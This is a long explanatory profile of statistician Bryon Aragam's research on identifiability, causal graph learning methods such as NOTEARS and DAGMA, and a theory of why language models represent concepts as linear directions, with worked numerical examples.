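# Bryon Aragam on identifiability and the origins of linear representations in language models

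## Aragam's career and his case for identifiability

Bryon Aragam is a statistician at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business who studies when researchers can recover the hidden structure behind data from the data alone. Statisticians have long studied this question, and it has become pressing in artificial intelligence because nobody designed the internal summaries that neural networks build of text and images. In 2024 Aragam, Victor Veitch and others published "On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models", a mathematical account of why language models represent concepts as directions in a vector space.

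According to the University of Chicago's *Bryon Aragam* page, Aragam earned his undergraduate degree at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, then a master's in applied mathematics and a PhD in statistics at UCLA. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher and project scientist in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon, where he and three co-authors developed NOTEARS, a method for learning causal graphs. He is an associate professor of econometrics and statistics at Chicago's Booth School of Business. He has also consulted for technology and marketing firms on topics including survey design and customer retention.

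His work combines two vocabularies. One comes from statistics, where a latent variable is a quantity that shapes the data but that nobody measures, such as the verbal ability that shapes a pupil's test scores. A mixing function turns latent variables into observed data. When the variables influence one another, a causal graph shows how, using arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a path back to where they started.

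A language model computes a list of numbers, called the context vector, from the text so far. It also holds a token vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To score each token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. A concept such as gender has a linear representation when all pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", are separated along the same direction.

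### One set of scores, two explanations

A model is identifiable when the distribution of the data determines its parameters, either exactly or up to harmless changes such as relabelling the latent variables or changing their units. The definition assumes the whole distribution is known, as it would be with unlimited data, so a bigger sample cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

The textbook example of a failure of identifiability is factor analysis, a century-old method that explains many measurements by a few latent variables, or factors. Moran and Aragam (2026) start from this example in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*. The model is x = Bz + noise, where x holds the measurements, z the factors, and B the loadings, which are how strongly each factor affects each measurement.

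Suppose a school gives three tests, and one analyst explains the scores with two independent standard Gaussian variables, verbal and mathematical ability. A second analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Her factors are general ability, (verbal + mathematical)/√2, and a tilt towards mathematics, (mathematical − verbal)/√2. Their loadings are as follows.

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | General | Tilt |
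|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Word problems | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

For a pupil with verbal ability 2 and mathematical ability 1, the first analyst predicts scores of 4, 2 and 3 before noise. The second analyst describes the same pupil as having general ability 2.12 and tilt −0.71, and her loadings predict the same scores.

This works for any rotation matrix P. If the loadings B become BP and the factors z become Pᵀz, the product is still Bz, because PPᵀ is the identity. The distribution of independent standard Gaussian factors is perfectly round, so rotating the factors doesn't change it, and both analysts assign the same probability to every possible set of scores. Since there are infinitely many rotations, infinitely many explanations fit equally well.

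Extra assumptions can single out one set of factors. One assumption that Moran and Aragam review is that each factor has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone. If the school adds a second vocabulary test and a second arithmetic test, the verbal and mathematical factors meet this requirement, but the tilt does not, because no test depends on it alone. Another option is to assume that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Their cloud is then no longer round, so rotating it changes its shape.

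Neural networks make the problem worse because they allow the mixing function f to be any nonlinear function. An analyst can then apply any invertible transformation m to the latent variables, not just a rotation, undo m inside f, and get the same data.

### Which way the arrow points

An analyst could know the latent variables perfectly and still not know which causes which. Suppose z₁ is standard Gaussian and z₂ is half of z₁ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.75. Both variables then have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Drawing z₂ first from a standard Gaussian, then setting z₁ to half of z₂ plus the same kind of noise, gives the same joint distribution. The two procedures differ only under an intervention, an outside change to how a variable is produced. If someone forces z₁ to equal 2, z₂ averages 1 under the first procedure and still averages 0 under the second.

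The reason is that, by the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution of two variables can be factored in either order. Graphs that encode exactly the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Without interventions or further assumptions, the distribution is not enough to identify one graph in the class.

Moran and Aragam therefore distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns the latent variables and the mixing function, from causal identifiability, which concerns the arrows between the latent variables. The school's analysts lacked statistical identifiability. Neither property implies the other, though in practice a researcher usually wants to know what the variables are before asking what happens when they change.

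### Building models that can be read

For models such as chatbots and image generators, Moran and Aragam distinguish generating data from understanding it. A model generates well if its output has nearly the same distribution as the real data, and an engineer can measure the difference without looking inside the model. Understanding means estimating the latent variables and the mixing function. The two analysts would produce equally realistic score sheets but give a headteacher different accounts of what a tutor might improve.

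Moran and Aragam argue that because the field has rewarded generation, it now has models whose internals the data do not determine. Two models can produce the same outputs but work in completely different ways, which makes it hard to certify the behaviour of either by explaining it afterwards. Such explanations also may not reflect what the original model computes. Moran and Aragam would rather build interpretable models "from the ground up", either by restricting the form of the model or by collecting richer data from several environments. This is the programme of causal representation learning, which seeks both the latent variables and the causal graph that connects them. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, state the problem more strongly, calling it "difficult if not impossible" to probe the representations of modern generative models.

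One piece of Moran and Aragam's evidence is weaker than it looks. They write that many explanation methods are provably no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, but the theorem they cite is about feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It does not cover methods that decompose a network's internal activations.

In an interview for Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, Aragam illustrated what he wants with a knob that changes colour and nothing else. He also insisted that a network of any size can have "interpretability baked in from the beginning", but he does not want to retrain a frontier model for months or years to get it. With Alex Markham and others, he has been adding to existing models a small "context module" that translates their learned latent variables into a handful of adjustable concepts.

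Moran and Aragam also concede that identifiability does not guarantee interpretability. They give the example of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Its answer is well defined but often has little meaning. In the school example, if all three tests have equal noise, PCA picks out the second analyst's axes, general ability and tilt, even if verbal and mathematical ability actually produced the scores.

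They split interpretability into two layers. The first is whether anyone can interpret a latent variable at all, and the second is whether it then corresponds to a meaningful concept. Identifiability partially helps with the first but not with the second. For example, "size" may mean physical size, file size or population. Researchers can't determine which by proving a theorem, so they need concept labels or other outside information.

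### Replies from those who open up trained models

The argument has a gap. Non-identifiability concerns what the data determine, but a trained network is a single object whose weights can all be inspected. There is a fact about what that network computes, even if another training run would have produced a different network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend on similar grounds the field that reverse-engineers trained networks. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits its model is well defined. They also admit that the field's success depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

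Uniqueness can also fail within a single network, which weakens this reply. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a given subnetwork allowed several consistent interpretations of what its neurons did. The researchers also started from only two candidate algorithms and found that the network implemented both perfectly, each in several places. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, so we don't know how bad the problem is there. But the result shows that incompatible explanations can each score perfectly on all the usual tests.

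Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could accept this and require only that an explanation predict behaviour or give control over it. Reverse-engineers have had some success by that standard. Chicago Booth credits them with removing circuits that cause biased outputs and locating the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests. That may be enough for someone who wants to remove a behaviour, but a biologist needs more to learn which process in the cell a latent variable represents.

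A different reply is that ordinary models are closer to identifiable than Aragam's argument suggests. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (ICLR 2026), Nelson, Fumero and colleagues ask whether independent training runs arrive at the same representations, up to a simple transformation and a small error. Earlier theory had shown that GPT-style models, given unlimited data and perfect training, learn the same context vectors every time up to an invertible linear transformation. The new theorem covers earlier layers. If a network's outputs are identifiable, its internal representations agree across runs up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²), where L measures how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. When those layers preserve distances exactly, L and the error are both zero.

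In practice the agreement is decent but far from perfect. For two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 22% of the diameter of the representation space when the researchers only reordered coordinates, and 13% after the best linear transformation. A linear transformation can change what each coordinate means, but it keeps parallel lines parallel, so a concept that lies along one direction in the first copy would still lie along one direction in the second.

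Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" to mean agreement between runs, while Moran and Aragam use the same term to mean that the data determine the latent variables themselves. Moran and Aragam's meaning is closer to what Nelson's group calls structural identifiability, where the representation matches whatever generated the data. Nelson's group also proves a structural identifiability result, but it assumes that the latent variables are independent, and a causal graph with even one arrow between them usually violates that assumption.

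It is still useful. Independent component analysis rotates a representation to make its coordinates as independent as possible. The team applied it, after rescaling, to a trained model of cell images to help separate biology from laboratory artefacts, and did not have to rebuild the model. They then tested whether a classifier could detect a given genetic change in cells from experimental batches it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the classifier's score rose from 0.663 to 0.705, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

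Researchers who use sparse dictionary learning, the most popular way of finding concepts in trained language models, have had to confront the identifiability problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector of internal activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry is a concept. Moran and Aragam mention the method as an alternative to their own and note that the dictionary has far more entries than the vectors have dimensions, whereas causal representation learning mostly assumes fewer latent variables than measurements.

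Two autoencoders trained on the same activations often disagree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two equally accurate autoencoders can share the dictionary and still describe the same input with different entries. They also prove that this ambiguity nearly disappears when the entries that actually occur together are close enough to perpendicular, which anyone can measure on a trained autoencoder. Small changes to the design made their autoencoders both more stable and more accurate. They call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for tools used in oversight and steering, which is roughly Aragam's position. It is still disputed whether the model itself must be identifiable or only the tool used to study it.

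### Abstraction, logic and causal reasoning

Aragam is interested in causal models and thinks current AI falls short in causal reasoning. His Chicago Booth biography, as of June 2026, lists abstraction, logic and causal reasoning as skills that generative models "still lack" and that genuinely autonomous intelligence needs. The abstract of an October 2025 talk, Purdue University's *Bridging Causality and Deep Learning with Causal Generative Models* (2025), is milder. It describes models as having "nascent capacities for reasoning and planning" but gaps in causal reasoning and in abstracting concepts. He had given a talk with the same title that August at the Joint Statistical Meetings, according to the American Statistical Association's *Bryon Aragam* (2025) programme page. His talk at the 2026 meetings was "Statistical Foundations of Causal AI", according to the association's *Bryon Aragam*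 (2026) page.

Aragam appears to have published nothing on AI risk or governance. He comes closest in *The Thinking Behind the LLM*, a Chicago Booth profile, where he compares current models to recent college graduates who are knowledgeable but need supervision.

The biography's list quickly became outdated. In September 2026, Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on September 8. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On November 24, the company released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional polyhedra. Sophie Huiberts's "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" and Gil Kalai's "The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...",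 both from that month, report that the disproof passed the proof checker Lean.

Logic should therefore come off the list. Abstraction is harder to judge. Proofs like these surely require some, but they begin from concepts that mathematicians had already defined, while Aragam works on how to form concepts in the first place from data such as pixels or gene readings. The proofs have no bearing on causal reasoning, because they start from axioms, and someone looking for causes has to start from data that may fit either direction of cause and effect.

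## Recovering causal graphs, measured and hidden

The simplest version of the problem has no latent variables. A researcher has measured everything that matters, say the levels of eleven proteins in thousands of cells, and wants to know which affect which. One approach is to score every possible causal graph by how well it fits the data and keep the best. But three variables allow 25 graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Exact methods become impractical at a few dozen variables. Faster methods typically change one arrow at a time and check each time that the change hasn't created a cycle.

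### From a search to a smooth constraint

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this search with ordinary numerical optimisation. Their method, NOTEARS, stores the graph of d variables as a d × d matrix W. The entry in row i and column j is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, and zero means no arrow. They then needed a smooth function of W that equals zero exactly when the graph has no cycles, and found this one:

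h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so W∘W squares every weight, which stops positive and negative weights from cancelling. The exponential of a matrix M is I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …, and each diagonal entry of Mᵏ adds up the weights of all routes from a variable back to itself in k steps. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries. Subtracting d removes the contribution of the identity matrix I and leaves a weighted count of loops.

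With two variables, let a be the weight of the arrow from the first to the second and b the weight of the arrow back. Then W∘W has eigenvalues ab and −ab, so h = eᵃᵇ + e⁻ᵃᵇ − 2 = 2cosh(ab) − 2. So h is 0 if either weight is 0 and about 1.09 if both are 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, h is about 0.01, and its slope with respect to b is ten times its slope with respect to a. Reducing h therefore mostly shrinks the weaker arrow.

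The fit score F(W) is the squared error from predicting each variable from its causes, plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which favours graphs with few arrows. NOTEARS minimises

F(W) + αh(W) + (ρ/2)h(W)²

in rounds. In each round, a standard solver adjusts all the weights at once. If h has not fallen to a set fraction of its previous value, the algorithm raises ρ and solves again. It then adds ρh(W) to α, which makes any remaining cycles more expensive in the next round. It stops when h is tiny, for example below 10⁻⁸, usually after fewer than ten rounds. Finally it deletes every arrow whose weight is below a threshold, including the faint ones that still close a cycle. The whole program takes about 50 lines of Python.

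The solver can get stuck at a suboptimal solution because the set of acyclic matrices is not convex. In tests with ten variables, where Zheng and colleagues could compute the best graph exactly, NOTEARS usually came close. On simulated data from graphs with many arrows, it clearly beat a leading greedy method. It did less well on the protein data, where biologists' consensus network for the eleven molecules has 20 arrows. NOTEARS proposed 16, and turning its graph into the consensus network took 22 additions, deletions and reversals, a count known as the structural Hamming distance. The greedy method also scored 22, so both did worse than an empty graph, which would have scored 20.

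NOTEARS can also miss long cycles, because it divides the weight of a k-step cycle by k!. A cycle of 13 variables with all weights equal to 1 gives h ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the stopping tolerance. *DAGMA* (Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar, 2022) replaces the exponential with −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s, which shrinks the contribution of long cycles far less. In the two-variable case with s = 1, this is −log(1 − a²b²), which rises to infinity as ab approaches 1 and so keeps the solver away from strong cycles. DAGMA also drops the multiplier α. It minimises μF(W) plus the new function while steadily reducing μ, which shifts the emphasis from fit to acyclicity. The new function takes roughly a tenth as long to compute as the exponential, and in linear simulations with up to 1,000 variables DAGMA was faster and more accurate than NOTEARS.

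### Variances that give away the order

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that the simulations had been too easy. A simulated effect usually inherits variance from its causes and then adds noise of its own, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. NOTEARS, which scores graphs by squared error, uses this pattern to infer which way the arrows point.

Suppose A has variance 1 and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. Least squares scores each graph by the total variance it leaves unexplained and selects the graph with the lower total.

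| Units | A → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| A in units ten times smaller | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 |
| Both standardised to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

So switching A from centimetres to millimetres reverses the arrow, and standardising leaves a tie.

In simulations modelled on the usual benchmarks, Reisach and colleagues found that on average more than 94% of directed paths ran from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. They wrote a deliberately crude baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and it matched NOTEARS. After they standardised the data, NOTEARS could recover neither the true graph nor even its Markov equivalence class. In the protein data, only 57% of paths followed the variance order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

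Aragam and his co-authors accepted the problem but attributed it to the score rather than the acyclicity constraint. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) replaced least squares with the Gaussian likelihood, which gives each variable its own noise variance. Changing a variable's units then changes its weights and noise variance but never adds an arrow.

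The likelihood alone cannot distinguish between graphs that generate the same distribution, so they added a penalty to favour the sparsest. The usual penalty grows with the size of each arrow's weight, so it penalizes strong arrows more than weak ones. Theirs rises until a weight reaches a small value δ and then stays flat, which makes it nearly a count of arrows. They proved that with small enough penalty settings, and as the sample grows, the best-scoring graphs are exactly the sparsest ones that can generate the distribution. Under faithfulness, the assumption that the distribution has no conditional independences beyond those the true graph implies, these graphs are the true graph's Markov equivalence class.

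That is a weaker result than the one NOTEARS seemed to achieve. In the example above, the new score ranks A → B and B → A equally in any units, which is correct for Gaussian data with unknown noise variances. Standardising the data made no difference to the new method in simulations with ten variables, but it made the results somewhat worse with 50, because the theorem applies to the best-scoring graph, which the solver may not find. On standardised data, NOTEARS and DAGMA did no better than an empty graph. Deng and colleagues cite work by Ng and colleagues (2024) that suggests the order of the variances may not fully explain this failure.

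Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026) followed up in November with *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, which made the theory more practical by giving error guarantees for finite samples and for yes/no and count data as well as Gaussian data. Again, the guarantees cover only the global optimum, which may not be what the solver returns.

Recent outside tests mostly support the 2021 criticism. *Composable Causality* (2026) tested DYNOTEARS, a time-series version of NOTEARS that Aragam helped develop, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false arrows and equals 1 for a perfect result. On raw data, DYNOTEARS scored 0.99 and sorting by variance scored 0.93. On standardised data, DYNOTEARS fell to 0.82, while a method that put the variables in random order scored 0.79. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed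 Acyclic Graphs* (2026) also gives variance as the probable reason DAGMA performs differently on raw and standardised data.

Using the variances is sometimes legitimate. In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review of the field, Ni (2026) points out that a linear Gaussian graph is fully identifiable if every variable has the same noise variance. Standardising destroys that information, so he treats standardising as a modelling choice rather than harmless preparation. Weichwald, one of the 2021 critics, has since broadened his criticism. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue that researchers accept some untestable assumptions and reject others largely by convention. By that standard, a biologist who can defend the units and the equal noise may sort by variance, but someone comparing incomes with blood pressures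 may not.

### When the causes are hidden

All these methods assume that no hidden variable affects two or more of the measured ones. Bello and colleagues concede that it is very difficult to find a real case where this holds. Hidden common causes made NOTEARS much less accurate in the ten-variable simulations in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), raising its average structural Hamming distance from 1.3 to 9.4. For some data, such as images, a graph of the measured variables would be useless even if it were correct. Moran and Aragam note that intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful. The interesting arrows connect latent variables such as shape and lighting.

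*Learning Latent Causal Graphs via Mixture Oracles* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) showed that counting clusters in the measurements can be enough to find the latent variables. The result assumes that each latent variable has a finite number of states and that different combinations of states produce different distributions of measurements. If a measurement depends on one on/off latent variable, its values form two clusters, and if it depends on two, they form four. In general, the number of clusters in a group of measurements is the product of the numbers of states of the latent variables that affect the group. Comparing the counts for different groups reveals which latent variables affect which measurements. The relative sizes of the clusters then give the joint distribution of the latent variables, which determines the latent graph up to Markov equivalence.

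This works under the subset condition, which requires that the measurements that depend on one latent variable do not all also depend on another. The condition is weaker than requiring each latent variable to have its own anchor measurements. For example, if three latent variables affect measurements 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 respectively, there are no anchors, but the subset condition holds. The weak point is the "oracle" in the title, a procedure assumed to count the clusters correctly, which is hard to do with real samples.

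*Identifiability of Deep Generative Models without Auxiliary Information* (2022), by the same four authors, studies continuous latent variables and neural-network decoders. It assumes that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions and that the decoder is one-to-one and piecewise affine, or made of flat pieces joined at creases. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, have this form. Within one flat piece, the data look like a fragment of a Gaussian mixture, and any fragment, however small, determines the whole mixture. Two models that fit the data equally well can therefore differ only by an affine transformation of the latent variables, which may stretch, rotate or shift them but not bend them. Recovering the individual variables also requires that they be independent within each component of the mixture,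 and that the ratio of a variable's variances in two components differ from one variable to the next.

Interventions make it possible to assume much less about the decoder. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes linear Gaussian relations among the latent variables but lets the decoder, or mixing function, be almost any smooth one-to-one map. The method requires one intervention on each latent variable, but it can be unknown which variable each intervention targets. The proof compares the probability density of the same data point in two environments. The unknown mixing function scales both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The ratio then depends on the difference between the two precision matrices, the inverses of the latent covariance matrices.

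A precision matrix in such a model is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each variable's causal mechanism. An intervention on one variable replaces only that variable's matrix, so each environment isolates a single mechanism. If the interventions remove every arrow into their targets, the latent variables are identifiable up to order and scale, and so is their graph. Weaker interventions reveal only which variables are upstream of which others.

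Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning Nonparametric Latent Causal Graphs with Unknown Interventions*, drop the linear and Gaussian assumptions and don't assume that the number of latent variables is known. They keep a version of the subset condition and need at most one intervention per latent variable. Their proof uses only which measurements stop being dependent on each other in which environments. It recovers the graph but not the values of the latent variables. It also cannot orient an isolated edge, which joins two latent variables that have no other latent neighbours. Intervening on the effect breaks the link between the two, while intervening on the cause leaves it intact. But since the targets are unknown, swapping cause and effect and relabelling the interventions gives the same pattern of dependence.

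### Fewer interventions than latent variables

Intervening on one variable at a time takes hundreds of interventions if there are hundreds of variables. Lee and colleagues showed that far fewer can suffice if each one targets several latent variables at once. In their model the measurements are X = BZ, where Z holds d latent variables and B is a linear decoder with linearly independent columns. Each latent variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, which need not be Gaussian. An intervention holds its targets fixed, removing both their incoming arrows and their noise. The result doesn't require knowing which variables each intervention targets.

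Their main condition is that for any two latent variables, some environment freezes the first but not the second, and another freezes the second but not the first. Suppose there are six latent variables and four environments, one per intervention. The environments form six different pairs, so each variable can be frozen only in its own pair. For any two of these pairs, each contains an environment the other lacks, so the condition holds.

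| Environment | Frozen | Free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁, z₂, z₃ | z₄, z₅, z₆ |
| 2 | z₁, z₄, z₅ | z₂, z₃, z₆ |
| 3 | z₂, z₄, z₆ | z₁, z₃, z₅ |
| 4 | z₃, z₅, z₆ | z₁, z₂, z₄ |

With ten interventions, the same trick covers 252 variables, because each can have its own set of five. In general, the number of interventions required grows like log d, whereas intervening on one variable at a time requires a number proportional to d. No method can do better than order log d in the worst case, even if all the variables are visible and all the targets are known.

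A frozen latent variable contributes no variation, so the data from environment 3 fill only the three-dimensional space spanned by the columns of B for z₁, z₃ and z₅. The first of the three estimation steps measures how many dimensions each combination of environments shares. In this example, every pair shares exactly one dimension and no three share any, which can only happen if there is one latent variable for each pair. This reveals the intervention targets, up to the names of the variables.

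The second step finds the decoder, B. The variable z₁ is free only in environments 3 and 4. The spaces for these two environments share a line, which is the column of B for z₁, up to scale. Repeating this for each variable gives the whole decoder, which the researcher can invert to obtain the latent variables.

The last step is to recover the graph, which requires two datasets without interventions, between which the noise of each latent variable has changed by a different factor. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the latent covariance matrices. Each vector t that solves Σ₁t = λΣ₂t gives the weights of a combination of latent variables that removes the influence of one variable's causes and leaves only its own noise. If z₂ is half of z₁ plus noise, one solution is (−0.5, 1), and the non-zero first entry gives the arrow from z₁ to z₂. If two variables' noise had changed by the same factor, any mixture of their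 two solutions would also be a solution, so the solutions would no longer identify the arrows.

Most results in causal representation learning stop at identifiability, which assumes unlimited data. Lee and colleagues also bound the error for a total of n samples. For decoders whose columns are not too close to parallel, the typical error in a column of B is of order √(r log(pn)/n), where p is the number of measurements and r is the largest number of latent variables free in any environment. With probability at least 1 − 1/(pn), the method recovers the graph exactly if the weakest arrow is stronger than a constant times √(d² log(pn)/n), where d is the number of latent variables. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the error takes four times as much data, and so does finding equally weak arrows among twice as many latent variables. The only earlier error bounds they know of, from Acartürk and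 colleagues (2024), shrink as n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as much.

The method needs strong assumptions. The mixing must be linear, which rules out pixel data. The measurements must have no noise, because noise in every measurement would spread the data over all p dimensions and blur the exact subspaces the method relies on. The interventions must also freeze a variable completely, which is hard to do. Lee and colleagues suggest gene-editing experiments that perturb several genes at once, but some of these only reduce a gene's activity, and the genes are measured variables, not the latent processes behind them.

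The change in noise levels is perhaps the oddest requirement, since few experimenters could arrange it on purpose, although Rothenhäusler and colleagues (2015) applied a similar condition to cell data. It also reduces the number of datasets saved in small problems. The six-variable example needs six datasets, four with interventions and two without. The main text reports no simulations, and the error bounds have unspecified constants, so it is hard to say how much data a laboratory would need.

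## Why language models come to represent concepts as directions

Language models train on ordinary text, mainly by predicting the next token, and nobody sets up interventions or separate environments for them. Yet they tend to learn linear representations of concepts such as gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022.

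The pattern doesn't always hold. Adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, including Aragam and Veitch, gave two explanations for why the pattern appears at all, one based on the statistics of text and the other on the training algorithm.

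### A language with two concepts

Their model reduces language to a set of yes/no concepts, such as royalty and gender. Each combination of concepts has its own token (the map from concepts to tokens is injective), so a token determines every concept. A context determines only some of the concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty, which is therefore a core concept of that context, but leaves gender open. The probabilities of "king" and "queen" then depend on the probability of each gender given royalty.

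With these two concepts, the language has four tokens and nine kinds of context, because a context can fix each concept at yes, fix it at no, or leave it open. With m concepts, it has 2ᵐ tokens and 3ᵐ kinds of context. The concepts may depend on one another, and a graph shows which are directly linked. A context can affect an open concept only through the concepts it fixes.

Write f(x) for the context vector of x and g(y) for the token vector of y. The softmax function turns their scores, or inner products, into probabilities:

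p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′. It cancels when we divide one token's probability by another's, so

ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)).

The right-hand side contains the concept difference for gender, so the odds of "king" over "queen" in different contexts constrain the direction of that difference.

### When the odds match

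Suppose 60% of people are male, whether or not they are royal. After any context that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" over "queen" and of "man" over "woman" are then both 60 to 40. Jiang and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the trained model reproduces these constant odds for every pair and every such context. Both concept differences then have an inner product of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, with each of these context vectors. Because these inner products match, the two differences have the same projection onto the space that the context vectors span, though their components orthogonal to that space can differ in any way.

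This resembles older explanations of word analogies, and Jiang and colleagues concede that the assumption is restrictive. In real text, the odds of "king" over "queen" need not equal the odds of "man" over "woman". The assumption also covers odds that the data leave undefined, such as those of "man" over "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where both words should have probability zero. If the genders are equally common, the log-odds are zero, so the projection is the zero vector and the theorem gives no direction.

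Jiang and colleagues also prove a version for concepts that depend on one another. If gender has k direct links to other concepts, then after a similar projection, its concept differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. The subspace is a single line if there are no links, but can have up to eight dimensions if there are three.

### What gradient descent adds

The second answer starts from contexts that do fix gender. When the context fixes it as female, "king" and "man" should have probability zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart and the vectors keep growing.

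Jiang and colleagues noticed a binary classification problem inside this process. Let f₁ be the vector for a context that fixes gender as male and leaves everything else open, and let f₀ be its female counterpart. Let Δ be the concept difference for one pair, such as g(king) − g(queen). The loss for that pair is

exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀),

which approaches zero as Δ·f₁ becomes very positive and Δ·f₀ very negative. Many directions of Δ would achieve this. Soudry and colleagues had shown in 2018 that for this kind of loss, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction, which separates the two classes by the widest gap. This is an implicit bias, because the algorithm reaches one particular solution among many that fit equally well. The max-margin direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, so with those two vectors held fixed, every male–female pair ends up pointing the same way.

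For example, suppose f₁ is fixed at (1, 0) and f₀ at (−1, 0), while the king–queen difference starts at (0, 3) and the man–woman difference at (0, −2). The two differences point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 (it would be 0 if they were perpendicular and 1 if they pointed the same way). Each training step moves a difference only along the context vectors, so the second coordinates never change. The first coordinate is the same for both differences and, if the steps are small, equals ln(1 + 2t), where t is the number of steps times the step size.

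| First coordinate | Training time t | Cosine between the two differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁴³ | 0.999 |

The theorem describes the limit of endless training, and getting close to that limit can take extremely long. No computer will run for 10⁴³ units of training time. But if both differences had started one-tenth as long, their cosine would have reached 0.97 by time 3.2. So the size of the random starting vectors matters a great deal in practice, although it doesn't affect the limit.

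The paper requires only that f₁ and f₀ differ, but the theorem also needs a slightly stronger condition. If f₁ were (2, 0) and f₀ were (1, 0), no Δ could have a positive inner product with f₁ and a negative one with f₀. The first coordinate would settle at about 0.23, and the two concept differences would stay almost opposite.

In real training the context vectors move too. With one context-side vector u, one token-side vector v and loss exp(−u·v), each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. Their sum grows while their difference shrinks, so both turn towards the direction of the sum. If they start perpendicular with length 1 and the steps are small, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.98 when u·v reaches 5, by which point the loss is below 0.01.

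Jiang and colleagues combine these two effects in their main theorem. When all the vectors are trained together, the concept differences for gender line up with one another and with f₁ − f₀. The proof assumes that the vectors start out perpendicular to one another, that the two context vectors start with the same length, and that the concept differences all start with the same length. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space roughly meet these conditions.

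The theorem covers only a small part of next-token prediction, because it involves two contexts and compares tokens only within pairs. In full training, many other contexts also affect the same vectors. In Jiang and colleagues' three-concept illustration, a model that learns only about the first two concepts represents the second with a direction that depends on the value of the first. Separating the two concepts requires a wider range of contexts.

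Jiang and colleagues argue plausibly, but do not prove, that the zero probabilities dominate the final directions because they require the largest inner products. In the published abstract, they say they have proved that the loss and the implicit bias produce linearity, which is too strong. Their wording in the preprint's abstract, that the two "promote" linear representations, is more accurate.

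### Concepts at right angles

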